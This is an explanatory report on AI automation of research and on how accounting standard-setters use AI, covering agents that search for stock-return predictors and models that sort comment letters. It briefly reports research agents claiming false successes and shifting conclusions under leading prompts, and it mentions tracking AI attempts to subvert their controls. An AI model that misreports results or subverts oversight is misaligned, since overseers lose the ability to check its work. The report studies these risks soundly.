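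Clark concedes that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, but argues that it may not have to, because the field advances mainly by enlarging a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is plausible for much of the engineering, and PostTrainBench and the NanoGPT speedrun give it some support. But nearly all the benchmarks he cites consist of verifiable tasks. Agents have done worse at choosing what to investigate and judging whether the result means anything, and a system that works without people would have to do both. Under the bottleneck formula, progress on the other steps cannot make up for failure at either.

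Other forecasts give earlier dates. Most of the researchers whom the company Gladstone AI interviewed for an October report, many of them at leading laboratories, expected recursive self-improvement to begin within three to 12 months. That milestone may be much easier to reach than Clark's, since self-improvement can begin while people still do part of the work. Cotra calculates that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But a bottleneck may be hard to see before it slows research, and METR's estimate of the current speed is too uncertain to support a precise date.

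### Measures that would help outsiders

Better data could at least narrow these disagreements. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a set of measures for companies, governments and independent researchers to track. They include:

| Measure | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time | Which tasks people have handed over, and which still hold them up |
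| How a company divides its computing power | How much of a speed-up could come from extra experiments |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital instead of staff | Whether machines are taking over from labour |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether agents have moved from coding to deciding |
| Errors that human review missed | Whether people can still check the agents' work |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert their instructions or controls | How far companies can trust agents with more freedom |

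The first measure comes closest to supplying p, and the second bears directly on Tadepalli's dispute with METR. Chan and colleagues consider figures on staffing, computing power and spending relatively easy for companies to collect. Looking back for errors that reviewers missed would take the most effort.

Such errors matter because automation can widen what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between the checking that research needs and the checking it gets. Agents produce more code and experiments than people can read, and researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to find mistakes. Agents could also narrow the gap by keeping detailed logs and checking one another. No single number would show which effect is larger, but it would be a clear warning if companies let AI make more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects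 in its work.

Companies may have good commercial reasons to keep some of these figures private. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could give such figures to auditors or report them confidentially to governments, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals. When CSET published its report in January, the first transparency laws for advanced AI did not focus on these measures, and the public knew almost only what companies volunteered. OpenAI now says the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress toward self-improvement.

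## Agents that search for new accounting measures

Agents have made their clearest progress on AI research tasks that a program can score. Finding a new accounting measure can be such a task, because a researcher can write a candidate as a formula and score it by how well it predicts stock returns. It would also be the simplest way for AI to contribute to an accounting standard. Two academic studies have run this search on a large scale. In one, an agent proposes formulas, sees how they performed and tries again. In the other, a program tries more than 30,000 combinations of accounting items, and language models write papers about the ones that appear to predict returns.

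### Sixty-six items and 24 operators

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Do Financial Research?*, confined Claude Opus 4.6 to a small formula language. It has 66 items, nearly all from companies' annual accounts, such as revenue, inventories and long-term debt. It also has 24 operators that combine them, including these:

| Operator | What it does |
|---|---|
| RATIO | Divides one item by another |
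| GROWTH | Gives the change since an earlier year as a share of the earlier value |
| MA | Averages an item over several years |
| IND_ADJ | Subtracts the median for the company's industry |
| SUMRANK | Ranks companies on two measures and adds the ranks |
| NEG | Reverses the sign |

Operators can nest up to six levels deep, which allows millions of formulas. One formula identifies "cash cows", companies that earn a lot but grow slowly. It subtracts the cost of goods sold from revenue, divides the result by total assets and compares this with the industry median. It then adds the company's rank on this measure to its rank for low asset growth.

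Before a formula reaches the data, a program checks its form. The parentheses must balance, every item and operator must be in the catalogue, each operator must have the right number of inputs, and the nesting must not go too deep. The program doesn't check whether a formula makes economic sense. Liu and colleagues argue that an agent free to write any code would waste much of its effort on bugs and could produce formulas that nobody can interpret. But the restriction also means that the agent can only recombine the 66 existing numbers, not propose a new one.

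People also picked the eight pairs of themes for the agent to search, such as profitability and investment, based on earlier research suggesting that the paired themes might interact. For each pair, the agent proposed five formulas, each with a predicted direction and an economic reason. A fixed program tested them and returned summary results, which the agent used to propose five more. At least one of these had to improve on an earlier failure, and at least one had to try a new mechanism. Seven rounds of five formulas for each of the eight pairs gave 280 proposals. The agent never saw the underlying data and could not change the test.

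### Six decades of stock returns as a score

The test uses US stock returns from July 1963 to December 2024. It leaves at least six months between the end of a company's financial year and the first return it tries to predict, so that investors could have read the accounts by then. Each month, it fits a line across all companies:

return = a + b × score + error

The score is the company's rank on the formula in question, and b is positive in months when high-ranking companies earned more. The program then averages b over all the months and divides by the uncertainty of that average:

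t = average of b / standard error of the average

An average of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1 gives t = 3. A worthless formula will have a t above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time by chance. Liu and colleagues counted a formula as successful if t passed 1.96 in the direction the agent had predicted.

### From 280 proposals to one

| Stage | Formulas left |
|---|---|
| Proposed | 280 |
| Ran without an error | 270 |
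| Predicted returns in the expected direction | 159 |
| Still mattered alongside the other successes for the same pair of themes | 38 |

Of the agent's 270 working formulas, 159 passed the first test. If all 270 had been worthless and the agent had learned nothing from the results, about seven would have passed, because chance produces the predicted direction only half the time. The agent's success rate rose from 44% in the first round to 78% in the sixth. A program that listed 99 standard ratios and growth rates without using a language model had a success rate of 34%.

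The rise is weaker evidence than it looks because every round used the same historical returns. The agent could improve by learning what predicts returns in general or by learning patterns that appear only in this data. The gap between the agent and the program also does not show how much the language model itself contributed, because the program searched within single themes and got no feedback.

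Liu and colleagues therefore put more weight on what happened to the last 38 formulas under stricter tests:

| Test | Formulas that passed |
|---|---|
| A higher threshold (t of 3.81) to allow for 365 formulas tested | 24 of 38 |
| Predicted returns after 2010 | 16 of 38 |
| Predicted returns in all seven periods examined | 12 of 38 |
| Earned returns that five known factors do not explain | 8 of 38 |
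| Added to the ten most similar published predictors | 9 of 34 |

The known factors are broad patterns in stock returns, such as the tendency of profitable companies' stocks to return more than those of unprofitable companies. Most of the 38 formulas captured these same patterns in new ways. The last test covers only 34 formulas because the other four overlapped too much with published predictors for the calculation to work.

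The paper says that about six to nine formulas survive the strictest filters. These numbers match the results of the last test alone, which nine formulas passed at the usual threshold and six at a threshold of 3. A formula can pass one test and fail another, and only one formula, which the agent named UltimateAlphaComposite, passed every test in the table. It ranks companies on two combinations of borrowing and expansion, then adds the ranks.

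Even this formula is hard to interpret. A higher score goes with higher returns when the formula is tested alone (t = 4.42), but with lower returns when it is tested alongside the ten other survivors from the same pair of themes (t = −4.69). The joint test only required a formula to matter in either direction, and 14 of the 38 survivors changed sign. This can happen when formulas overlap heavily, which makes their separate contributions hard to identify.

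### One formula with numbers

The agent called another of its formulas LeveragedPPEGrowth. PPE stands for property, plant and equipment, the buildings and machines that a company uses.

score = −(debt / total assets) × growth in PPE

Here are three invented companies, with amounts in millions of dollars:

| Company | Debt | Total assets | PPE last year | PPE this year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
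| A | 400 | 1,000 | 500 | 600 | −0.40 × 0.20 = −0.08 |
| B | 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 600 | −0.10 × 0.20 = −0.02 |
| C | 400 | 1,000 | 500 | 450 | −0.40 × −0.10 = +0.04 |

A and B expanded equally fast, but A has four times as much debt, so the formula gives it the lowest score and predicts the lowest return. C has as much debt as A but shrank, so it ranks highest.

The agent took four rounds to find this formula. It first multiplied growth in assets by new borrowing, on the theory that companies expanding with outside money are building empires. In the third round, it replaced new borrowing with total existing debt, reasoning that expansion is more reckless when the balance sheet is already strained. That gave t = 4.35. Replacing growth in all assets with growth in PPE raised t to 5.39.

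LeveragedPPEGrowth did better than any other formula in the comparison with published predictors (t = 4.75) and worked in all seven periods. But after adjustment for the five known factors, its returns were not distinguishable from zero (t = −0.37). Liu and colleagues nevertheless list it in their slides as one of two formulas that "survive everything". In the paper, they conclude more cautiously that the agent found a new way to reach known returns rather than a new source of them.

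### Thirty thousand tests

Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, searched far more widely and put much less thought into each candidate. A program generated 31,460 candidate measures by dividing one accounting item, or its yearly change, by another item. This stage did not use a language model.

With that many tests, luck becomes a serious problem. If m predictors are all worthless and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, the expected number of false successes is

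m × 0.05 = 30,000 × 0.05 = 1,500

Someone who saw only one of those 1,500 might reasonably be impressed by its t-statistic above 1.96. The usual remedy is to raise the threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false success below 5%. This raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.81 for the 365 formulas that Liu and colleagues counted, and would raise it to about 4.8 for 30,000. The correction can be too strict when the tests overlap. Of Liu and colleagues' 38 formulas, 24 passed the Bonferroni correction and 30 passed a milder one, which limits the expected share of successes that are false.

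Novy-Marx and Velikov kept the threshold at 1.96 and added more hurdles:

| Hurdle | Predictors left |
|---|---|
| All combinations | 31,460 |
| No duplicates, and enough companies and years of data | 17,074 |
| Returns differ between the top and bottom tenths of companies | 7,102 |
| Returns differ between the top and bottom fifths | 1,249 |
| The same, with fifths based on companies on the New York Stock Exchange | 808 |
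| The same, with large companies counting for more | 640 |
| Six known factors do not explain the difference | 183 |
| The predictor adds to closely related published ones | 96 |

About 854 of the 17,074 predictors would have passed the first significance test by chance alone (17,074 × 0.05). Since 7,102 passed, luck probably does not explain most of them. The later hurdles remove fewer lucky predictors than independent tests would, because they reuse the same companies and returns. A predictor that passed by luck when companies were divided into tenths has a good chance of passing again when they are divided into fifths. If the hurdles were independent, only about 43 worthless predictors would pass two of them (17,074 × 0.05²) and about two would pass three.

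The last two hurdles mainly test whether a predictor is new, and they can raise the share of lucky ones. Known factors often explain a real pattern but are less likely to explain a chance one. If 40 of the 640 predictors were lucky, and 30 of those were among the 183 that survived the adjustment for known factors, the lucky share would rise from 6% (40/640) to 16% (30/183). The same concern applies to the novelty tests in Liu and colleagues' study.

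The final list also contains far fewer distinct ideas than formulas. In the appendix to the first version, 37 of the predictors divide the yearly change in common stock by different quantities, and 22 do the same with the yearly change in newly issued long-term debt. If the pattern in common stock were due to chance, dozens of the successful predictors could fail together.

An earlier study gives some idea of how much to discount such results. Hou, Xue and Zhang, whom Liu and colleagues cite, retested 452 published predictors under standard procedures and found that 65% failed. The share rose to 82% after they corrected for multiple testing.

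### Testing the search as well as the formula

New data would be the best protection against luck, but collecting enough returns would take decades. Pan, Ding and Giesecke (2026), in *Agentic Empirical Asset Pricing*, propose repeating the whole search at a series of past dates. For example, a researcher could give an agent data up to 1999, freeze its formulas, score them on returns from 2000, and then repeat the process with each date moved forward a year. If the agent keeps finding formulas that work in the following year, its method probably deserves some trust. A single search can succeed because the method is sound, because information from the future leaked in, or because the period happened to suit the method, and the winning formula's record does not show which.

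None of the earlier systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed had held back any data. Liu and colleagues didn't either, because they wanted to study how the agent learned from the full history. They suggest that sceptics treat the surviving formulas as promising candidates, and they recommend testing them on later years or other markets.

Re-running the search can't remove every leak. A model built in 2026 was trained on the past 25 years of finance research, so even if an agent is restricted to data from 1999, its model may still contain information about which predictors worked afterwards. Pan and colleagues argue that this risk varies by task and is mild in theirs.

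### When the agent sets its own standard of proof

In both searches, the language model did not control the test. Chang Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, let agents control it. They received 700 months of simulated returns with eight possible predictors, chose their own methods, and judged whether their forecast would beat the historical average. Because the data were simulated, Liu knew which samples contained a real predictor.

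In 110 samples that contained none, four agents claimed success between 16% and 44% of the time, compared with 8% for a conventional test that allowed for the number of predictors. Liu then added an instruction to claim success only if the result would pass at the 5% level after allowing for everything the agent had tried. These are the results for the three commercial models:

| Agent | False successes, before | After | Real predictors found, before | After |
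|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

A one-sentence instruction almost eliminated the false successes, but the two GPT models then missed nearly every real predictor. Before the instruction, the agents' high detection rates came largely from accepting weak evidence. None of the three agents clearly did better than an equally lenient conventional test. The simulations contained at most one simple predictor, which the conventional test examined directly, so more inventive methods had little opportunity to help.

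The agents were also easy to sway. In a separate experiment, Liu told them either that earlier research supported the signal or that the signal was very unlikely to work. With the same data, Opus claimed success in 61% of samples after the encouraging statement and 32% after the discouraging one, and Terra did so in 87% and 34%. Such statements can't change the result of a fixed test, which is a good reason to keep the final judgment outside the agent.

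### Several theories for one result

Finance journals usually expect an economic explanation as well as a formula, and Novy-Marx and Velikov had language models write explanations for their 96 formulas. GPT-3.5 gave each predictor a professional-sounding name, such as "Operating Liquidity Margin" for current assets divided by earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote the papers around a standard report of the statistical results. Novy-Marx and Velikov told the model that the predictor worked for stock returns and asked it to explain why in about 300 words of economic reasoning, with citations. Some of the works it cited did not exist.

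The number of papers differs between accounts of the study because the team ran the process again with a newer model:

| Version | Predictors | Papers for each | Total | Model that wrote the papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, January 2025 | 96 | 3 | 288 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Journal article, 2026 | 95 | 4 | 380 | Claude Opus 4.1 |

The figure of 95 comes from Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*. The other details of the later run come from Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*. The working paper's appendix also lists only 95 predictors, and its sequence of labels skips one. According to a summary by Novy-Marx and Velikov, the first run needed about a day of computing for the data mining and less than a minute to write each paper.

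The later run produced four papers for each predictor, all using the same statistical results. One was based on the slow spread of information among investors, one on companies' production decisions, and one on households' consumption, while the fourth could use any theory. Novy-Marx and Velikov call this practice industrialized HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), and they credited the papers to a fictional author named I. M. Harking.

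A theory written after the result can be correct. Novy-Marx and Velikov point out that Newton, according to legend, saw the apple fall before he explained it. The difficulty is in what the theory adds to the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds that the pattern is real, given a theory = odds before × P(theory if real) / P(theory if luck)

Here P(theory if real) is the chance that someone could find a convincing theory for a real pattern, and P(theory if luck) is the chance that someone could find one for an accidental pattern. Suppose the odds that a pattern is real are one to three before anyone offers a theory. If researchers can explain 90% of real patterns but only 30% of accidental ones, a convincing theory triples the odds to one to one. If a language model can explain every pattern, both chances are 100%, and the odds stay at one to three however good the theory sounds.

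Human theories may not have added much either. Novy-Marx and Velikov cite a study by Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann that compared predictors from peer-reviewed papers with predictors from plain data mining. Both kinds kept only about half their predictive power on new data.

A theory adds more if it comes before the test, because it picks one formula in advance instead of explaining the best of 30,000. A theory that comes afterwards can still add something by predicting a result that nobody has checked. For example, if companies with a high score earn more because they are riskier, the extra return should continue after everyone knows about it. If they earn more because investors overlook something in the accounts, the extra return should shrink once a paper points it out. Novy-Marx and Velikov recommend judging theories partly on such new predictions.

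Liu and colleagues' agent had to give a reason before each test, which is some protection against fitting reasons to results, but over several rounds it could still do so. It first proposed that companies with high profits per dollar of research spending would earn higher returns, and the data showed the opposite. It then decided that heavy research spending was itself a good sign, and combined this with profitability in a new formula that reached t = 4.90. The revised theory agrees with earlier finance research and may well be right, but the agent tested it on the same returns that had suggested it.

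### Why a good predictor may be a bad reporting rule

Liu and colleagues classified 198 of the agent's 280 proposals as new combinations of known ingredients, 71 as variants of known predictors and 11 as rediscoveries. The new combinations succeeded 62% of the time and the rediscoveries 18%. The agent invented accounting measures in the sense that nobody appears to have published these formulas before, but all of them start from figures that existing rules define. LeveragedPPEGrowth, for example, uses a company's debt, and an accounting standard has to define what counts as debt.

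A change in that definition would change the score. If a new rule required Company A to show $100 million of leases on its balance sheet, as both a debt and an asset separate from PPE, its debt would rise to 500 out of 1,100. Its score would fall from −0.08 to about −0.09, even though the business had not changed.

Predicting returns is also a strange test for a reporting rule. If every investor read the accounts correctly and share prices adjusted at once, an accurate figure for debt would predict no unusual returns, because the price would already reflect it. Removing the figure would still leave investors much worse informed. A search based on returns favours information that investors have neglected or that signals risk, and it can reject a figure because everyone already relies on it.

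A standard has to meet at least three further requirements, and neither study tested any of them.

**Auditors must be able to check the number.** The arithmetic in LeveragedPPEGrowth is easy, but its inputs depend on estimates. If a company spreads the cost of a $100 million machine evenly over five years, the machine appears in the accounts at $80 million after one year. Over ten years, it would appear at $90 million. Existing standards and audits limit such choices, and both studies benefit from that work. A standard that introduced a new kind of figure would need its own rules for the inputs, and someone would have to test whether different auditors reached similar answers.

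**Companies must not be able to manipulate it easily.** No company had a reason to manage its score from 1963 to 2024, because the score did not exist yet. If investors started to watch it, Company A could use $200 million of cash to repay debt on the last day of the year and borrow the money again a week later. Its debt on the reporting date would be $200 million out of $800 million, and its score would improve from −0.08 to −0.05. Historical data can't show how common this would become, because the new standard would create the motive.

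**Every company that an accounting standard covers must be able to use it.** Liu and colleagues left out the smallest listed companies, which make up about 60% of stocks but only 3% of market value. For five of the eight pairs of themes, they also left out banks and other financial companies. Both choices are normal in finance research, but a general standard on debt or equipment can't leave out banks. Novy-Marx and Velikov required data for only 30 companies at a time. Private companies have no share price, so a test based on stock returns can't cover them, and they can't use many of the formulas because those need a share price as an input.

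Liu and colleagues mention accounting measurement as a possible future use of their framework, provided that people can write candidate measures in a restricted language and score them with a stable test. Parts of such a test are easy to imagine. Several auditors could calculate the same figure independently, and a program could measure how much their results differed. A second agent could try to improve a company's score without changing its business. The program could also count the companies that lack the necessary data. Replacing stock returns as the measure of usefulness would be harder, because lenders, shareholders and managers may want different things from the same accounts.

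## How accounting standards boards use AI now

No accounting board has announced a search for new measures like the ones in those two studies, and none appears to have adopted a standard that an AI originated. The AI uses boards have disclosed start from text people wrote. Boards use language models to turn finished standards into digital labels and to look through company reports, and they may soon use them to summarize comment letters.

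A chatbot may still have written a sentence in a standard without anyone recording it. According to the Australian Accounting Standards Board's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement*, all its staff got access to Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant that can draft text, in 2025. They may use AI for data analysis, research, routine office work and policy support. The board does not plan to use AI where it could significantly affect the public without a human intermediary. That limit would presumably apply to binding rules on company accounts.

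The IFRS Foundation has a financial reason to automate. Just over a quarter of the jurisdictions that require its accounting standards help to pay for the IASB, and inflation has reduced what their contributions buy (IFRS Foundation, 2025). The foundation reported this after an October 2025 meeting at which its trustees also discussed generative AI. In June, its chief technology officer had told the trustees that AI might improve the organization's functions and processes (IFRS Foundation, *Meeting summary*, 2025).

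### An agent that drafts labels

Companies that report digitally attach a machine-readable label to each figure, so a program can collect, for example, every company's lease debt without interpreting the reports. The IFRS Foundation publishes the official list of labels for its standards, called a taxonomy, and has to update it when a standard requires something new. In October 2025 its staff showed advisers an AI agent that drafts these updates. The IFRS Foundation's *Use of AI in taxonomy development* (2025) describes this work as exploratory and gives saving time and money as one of its aims. The agent, which answers requests using a long prompt and a set of linked documents, is much simpler than agents that run experiments.

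Suppose a new rule required companies to report depreciation on leased assets, split between buildings and machines. The agent's job would look roughly like this:

| Task | Result for the invented rule |
|---|---|
| Find and summarize the requirement | Report depreciation on leased assets, by type of asset |
| Propose a label, its type and the paragraph it comes from | "Depreciation on leased assets", an amount of money, paragraph 12 |
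| Compare it with the existing list | Add a new label or amend an old one |
| Place it in the hierarchy | Under "Depreciation" |
| Identify the axis, the category that splits the figure | "Type of asset", with buildings and machines as its values |
| State the arithmetic | Buildings + machines = total |
| Choose a group | The note on leases |

The staff first decided what output they needed and divided the work into subtasks. They linked the taxonomy team's policies and guidelines, wrote detailed instructions with an example for each subtask, and revised the instructions after testing. They also set the model's temperature low. Temperature (T) controls how often a model departs from its likeliest answer. If the model would give answer i with probability pᵢ at a temperature of 1, at another temperature it gives that answer with probability

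pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum covers all possible answers. With two answers at 60% and 40%, lowering T to 0.2 changes the odds to about 88% and 12%. The output becomes more uniform, but if the likelier answer is wrong, the model also makes that mistake more often.

The staff published the agent's output for an amendment on contracts for electricity from sources that depend on nature, such as wind. The agent marked an axis as new although the taxonomy already contained it. If nobody had noticed, companies could have split the same figure along two axes, and a program searching for one axis would have missed the companies using the other. The agent also tried to underline new labels, but the formatting code appeared as text, which did no harm.

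Inconsistency is a bigger problem. When different users gave the agent the same standard, it did not always find all the presentation requirements. Reviewers can see a wrong label, but they have to read the standard themselves to notice a missing one. Repeating the task has limited benefit. If each run independently missed 10% of the requirements, three runs together would miss only 0.1%, but runs of the same model are likely to overlook the same difficult passages.

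The staff reported that accuracy had improved with testing, but gave no error rate. They warned that models can produce plausible output that is conceptually wrong, and that there was no established method for reviewing it. For now, they recommend treating the agent as a brainstorming partner, asking it how confident it is, and running extra checks. They also fill gaps in their own written policies when the agent's mistakes expose them.

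The IFRS Foundation's *Meeting summary* (2025) for October records general support from the advisers, who thought that reassigning staff needed more attention than the risk of redundancies. They also suggested using AI to look for inconsistencies in the taxonomy, since these can reveal inconsistencies in the standards. That would give AI some influence over the content of a standard, although the board would still have to decide whether an inconsistency was a mistake. Advisers also urged the Foundation to consider digital use while writing a standard instead of afterwards.

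The staff planned to move the agent to newer models and build a separate one for sustainability standards, but no later version has appeared in the advisers' published discussions. In December, one adviser asked for the guide to the taxonomy's design in a web format that generative AI could read more easily, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Meeting summary* (2025). The following March, the advisers reviewed proposed labels for a new standard on price-regulated companies, but the Foundation's *Meeting summary* (2026) does not mention whether the agent helped draft them.

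### Scanning company reports

The IASB also uses AI to find out how companies apply its disclosure rules. In a speech the day before his term as the board's chair ended on 30 June 2026, Andreas Barckow said that AI can check large numbers of financial reports from around the world against specific requirements in a fraction of the time staff used to need (Barckow, 2026). The results could help the board in later reviews of its standards because they show what companies actually disclose.

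Barckow gave no accuracy figures, and even a fairly accurate scan can mislead when what it looks for is rare. Suppose 40 of 1,000 reports omit a required disclosure. A model that catches 90% of the omissions and wrongly flags 5% of the other reports will flag 36 reports correctly and 48 incorrectly, so more than half of its findings are false. Staff can remove the false ones by reading the 84 flagged reports, but they won't find the four omissions the model missed unless they also sample the rest.

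### What Barckow would leave to people

Barckow concluded that the human role remains essential, "at least for now", and the argument for human judgment starts with the standards. Different people wrote them over 50 years, and some requirements exist only because the board needed them to finish a standard or win acceptance for it. The standards also contain exceptions, optional treatments, differences in terminology and even inconsistencies.

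He was right to add the qualifier, because this argument depends on what models can do. The IASB publishes the reasons for its decisions and debates them in public meetings, so a model could learn from the record why many of the exceptions exist. It would have more trouble with unrecorded compromises, as would an accountant new to the profession.

Barckow attached no such qualifier to listening. He argued that people are more likely to trust a decision they disagree with if they feel heard and understand the reasoning, and that automation cannot do this part of the board's work. This is a claim about how people react, so a more capable model would not make it false. But he offered no evidence for it, and a small company that has never met with the IASB might be content with a machine that asked good questions in the company's own language.

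Barckow's main worry was training. Experienced accountants learn when a figure deserves a second look by doing the analysis themselves for years and making mistakes. The disclosure scans take over some of that work. A junior employee who receives a table of results instead of reading 200 reports may not learn what a normal report looks like, and so may not know which entries to doubt. Barckow asked how the next generation of accountants, auditors and standard-setters would learn, and said he had no answer.

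### From refusal to consultation

In February 2023, a trustee asked Richard Jones, chair of the US Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), about chatbots. He replied, "No, we're not going to use it to write our standards", but he was interested in how investors used AI to process financial data, according to *U.S. Accounting Rulemakers Studying How Investors Use Artificial Intelligence to Consume Financial Data* (Lugo, 2023).

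By April 2024, when national standard-setters met in Seoul, they were discussing what to use it for. At the end of the session, a poll asked the audience which tasks they would consider giving to AI tools. IAS Plus' *AI in standard setting* (2024) lists the answers in order of support:

1. Reviewing the research literature on a topic
2. Analysing survey results
3. Analysing comment letters
4. Analysing disclosures and financial statements
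5. Checking whether different rules and guidance are consistent
6. Assessing how common a type of transaction is

All six tasks help a board gather or organize evidence, and none involves writing a rule. The standard-setters had just heard about a model that checked 11,000 sustainability reports against a set of recommendations on climate disclosure. They had also heard that models often produced unsupported statements and inaccurate citations. One suggestion that went a little further than the list was that several models could each argue from a different perspective, with another model mediating, to give the staff ideas they might not have had themselves.

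The FASB has since asked its advisers about the subject repeatedly. Its main advisory council discussed the effects of technology on standard-setting in September 2025, according to Deloitte's *FASB Releases FASAC Meeting Recap* (2025). Its committee on public markets discussed the same topic, including AI, that November, according to Deloitte's *FASB Releases PMAC Meeting Recap* (2025). The committee returned to it in May 2026 and also discussed companies' greater use of AI in their accounting, according to Deloitte's *FASB Posts Highlights of PMAC’s May 14 Meeting*. These recaps list no decision to let AI write standards, so Jones's 2023 answer may well still hold. But the FASB now treats AI as a question about standards as well as about investors' software.

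Lugo's *As AI Advances, XBRL Faces Fresh Questions Over Cost and Value* reports a disagreement at the advisory council's March 2026 meeting about XBRL, the system of digital labels that US regulators require. Yin Luo of Wolfe Research said investors wanted to keep the labels because they lead to the exact figure, while an AI tool has to interpret the text. Joe Holmes, chief accounting officer at Thermo Fisher Scientific, expected that the labels would eventually stop being worth their cost. Jones told the council that a large investment firm had shown the FASB an internal tool that compiled financial data without using the labels.

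If Holmes is right, the IFRS Foundation's agent is automating a job that may disappear. Software and data companies gave the Foundation's advisers the opposite view in October 2025. They already used AI to choose labels for company reports and said the taxonomy's structure made the AI more efficient. They may be right about current tools, but they also earn money from tagging.

Disclosure Hub's *The impact of changes in technology* quotes Armand Capisciolto, chair of Canada's Accounting Standards Board, asking whether the length of a report still matters if investors have a machine read it, and whether boards should write standards so that AI can apply them properly. Changing the wording of standards would not be enough for that. To apply an IFRS standard, a model also needs the board's published reasoning, the examples and the decisions of the committee that interprets the standards, and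 users often can't tell whether it was trained on them. Capisciolto also asked whether AI would help organizations that lack the staff for complex standards, or widen the gap between them and richer ones. Like Barckow, he wondered where junior accountants would develop judgment.

### How language models sort comment letters

Comment-letter analysis came third in the Seoul poll, and by October 2025 the IFRS Foundation was investigating the use of AI to summarise consultation responses. The boards have not published tests of such a system, but researchers at two universities have analysed letters to the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting public companies report every six months instead of every quarter.

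Zach (2026), in *SEC Semi-Annual Reporting Proposal Tracker (S7-2026-15)*, had Claude classify each letter's position three times under different instructions and used the majority result. Claude was told to look for the dominant position in one reading, to count the letter as opposed unless it explicitly endorsed the proposal in another, and to count it as conditional unless the writer's position was unmistakable in the third. Zach used the same method to classify the writers, for example as accountants or investors, and to identify which of 20 kinds of argument each letter made. He then repeated the exercise with ChatGPT on 137 of the letters.

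Raw agreement between two models can look impressive when most letters take the same side. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Claude and ChatGPT agreed on the position of 132 of the 137 letters, or 96.4%. Two raters assigning positions at random, in the same proportions, would have agreed on about 68%, so κ ≈ (0.964 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

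| Question | All three Claude readings agreed | Claude and ChatGPT majorities agreed | κ between the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What position does the letter take? | 86.1% | 96.4% | 0.89 |
| What kind of person wrote it? | 92.3% | 83.2% | 0.62 |
| Which arguments does it make? | 54.4% | 24.8% | 0.48 (average over arguments) |

The models had the most trouble with the arguments, which are what a standards board most needs to know. The last row uses a strict test, counting two lists of arguments as agreeing only if they match completely. But the models also disagreed systematically. When told to include every argument a letter might plausibly make, ChatGPT found an average of 4.50 per letter and Claude found 2.84. When told to call ambiguous letters conditional, ChatGPT used that label 83 times and Claude used it 36 times. A board that switched models between the first and second drafts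 of a standard could mistake the change of model for a change in public opinion.

Agreement between models also doesn't prove that either is right, since both may misread a letter in the same way. Claude classified 240 of the 273 letters in Zach's regression as opposed to the proposal, so labelling every letter as opposed would have matched 88% of Claude's answers. To measure accuracy, a board would need experienced staff to classify a sample of letters without seeing the model's answers. The sample would need enough supportive and conditional letters to test the difficult cases.

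Responses to boards' own consultations are probably harder to sort. The SEC proposal offered companies an option that people could simply favour or oppose. But an exposure draft usually asks a series of technical questions, and a company may accept the principle, reject one definition and ask for another year to comply.

Counting the letters for and against a proposal can also give a very different picture from reading their reasons. The C. Aubrey Smith Center's *Comment letter analyses* (2026) covers 310 letters received by 22 May. Overall, 89% objected to the SEC's proposal. Among the 30 letters that the Center classed as substantive, only 40% did, which implies that about 94% of the others objected. Auditors and accounting firms in the substantive group all supported the proposal, some with caveats. A summary that reported only the 89% would be accurate but would hide the division among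 the people who argued their case in detail. The FASB has said that its outreach to investors is more than a polling exercise, because it wants to know why investors hold their views and how they would use the information.

### When letters cost almost nothing to write

Accounting consultations are small enough for people to read every letter. The 2020 revision of the IASB's due process rules drew 53 letters, according to the IFRS Foundation, and the latest revision drew 39. If an agent can produce a research paper for about $9, as the Cornell team found, a two-page letter would cost almost nothing. Suppose someone added 400 machine-written letters to the 39. At an hour per letter, reading them all would take 11 working weeks instead of one, and the original letters would make up 9% of the total.

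People organized letter-writing campaigns long before language models existed, and the Center detected five template letters in the SEC's file. Software can group letters that share wording, but a language model can make the same point in 400 different ways. The board would then have to group letters by argument, which is where Zach's two models agreed least. Neither Zach nor the Center reports how many of the SEC letters a machine wrote.

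A flood of repeated opinions should not change the outcome if board members weigh reasons, as their rules require. False evidence is more dangerous. If a letter from an invented finance director claims that a new rule would cost the company $2 million a year, the board may use that figure when it judges costs and benefits. Staff could ask commenters to identify themselves and call a sample of them, but this takes time and might discourage people who prefer not to attract attention.

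AI writing tools could also improve a consultation. Small companies rarely have a specialist who can answer 20 technical questions, but a model could explain the proposal to them and turn their experience into a clear response. If the board's software discarded every letter that looked machine-written, the board would lose these responses too.

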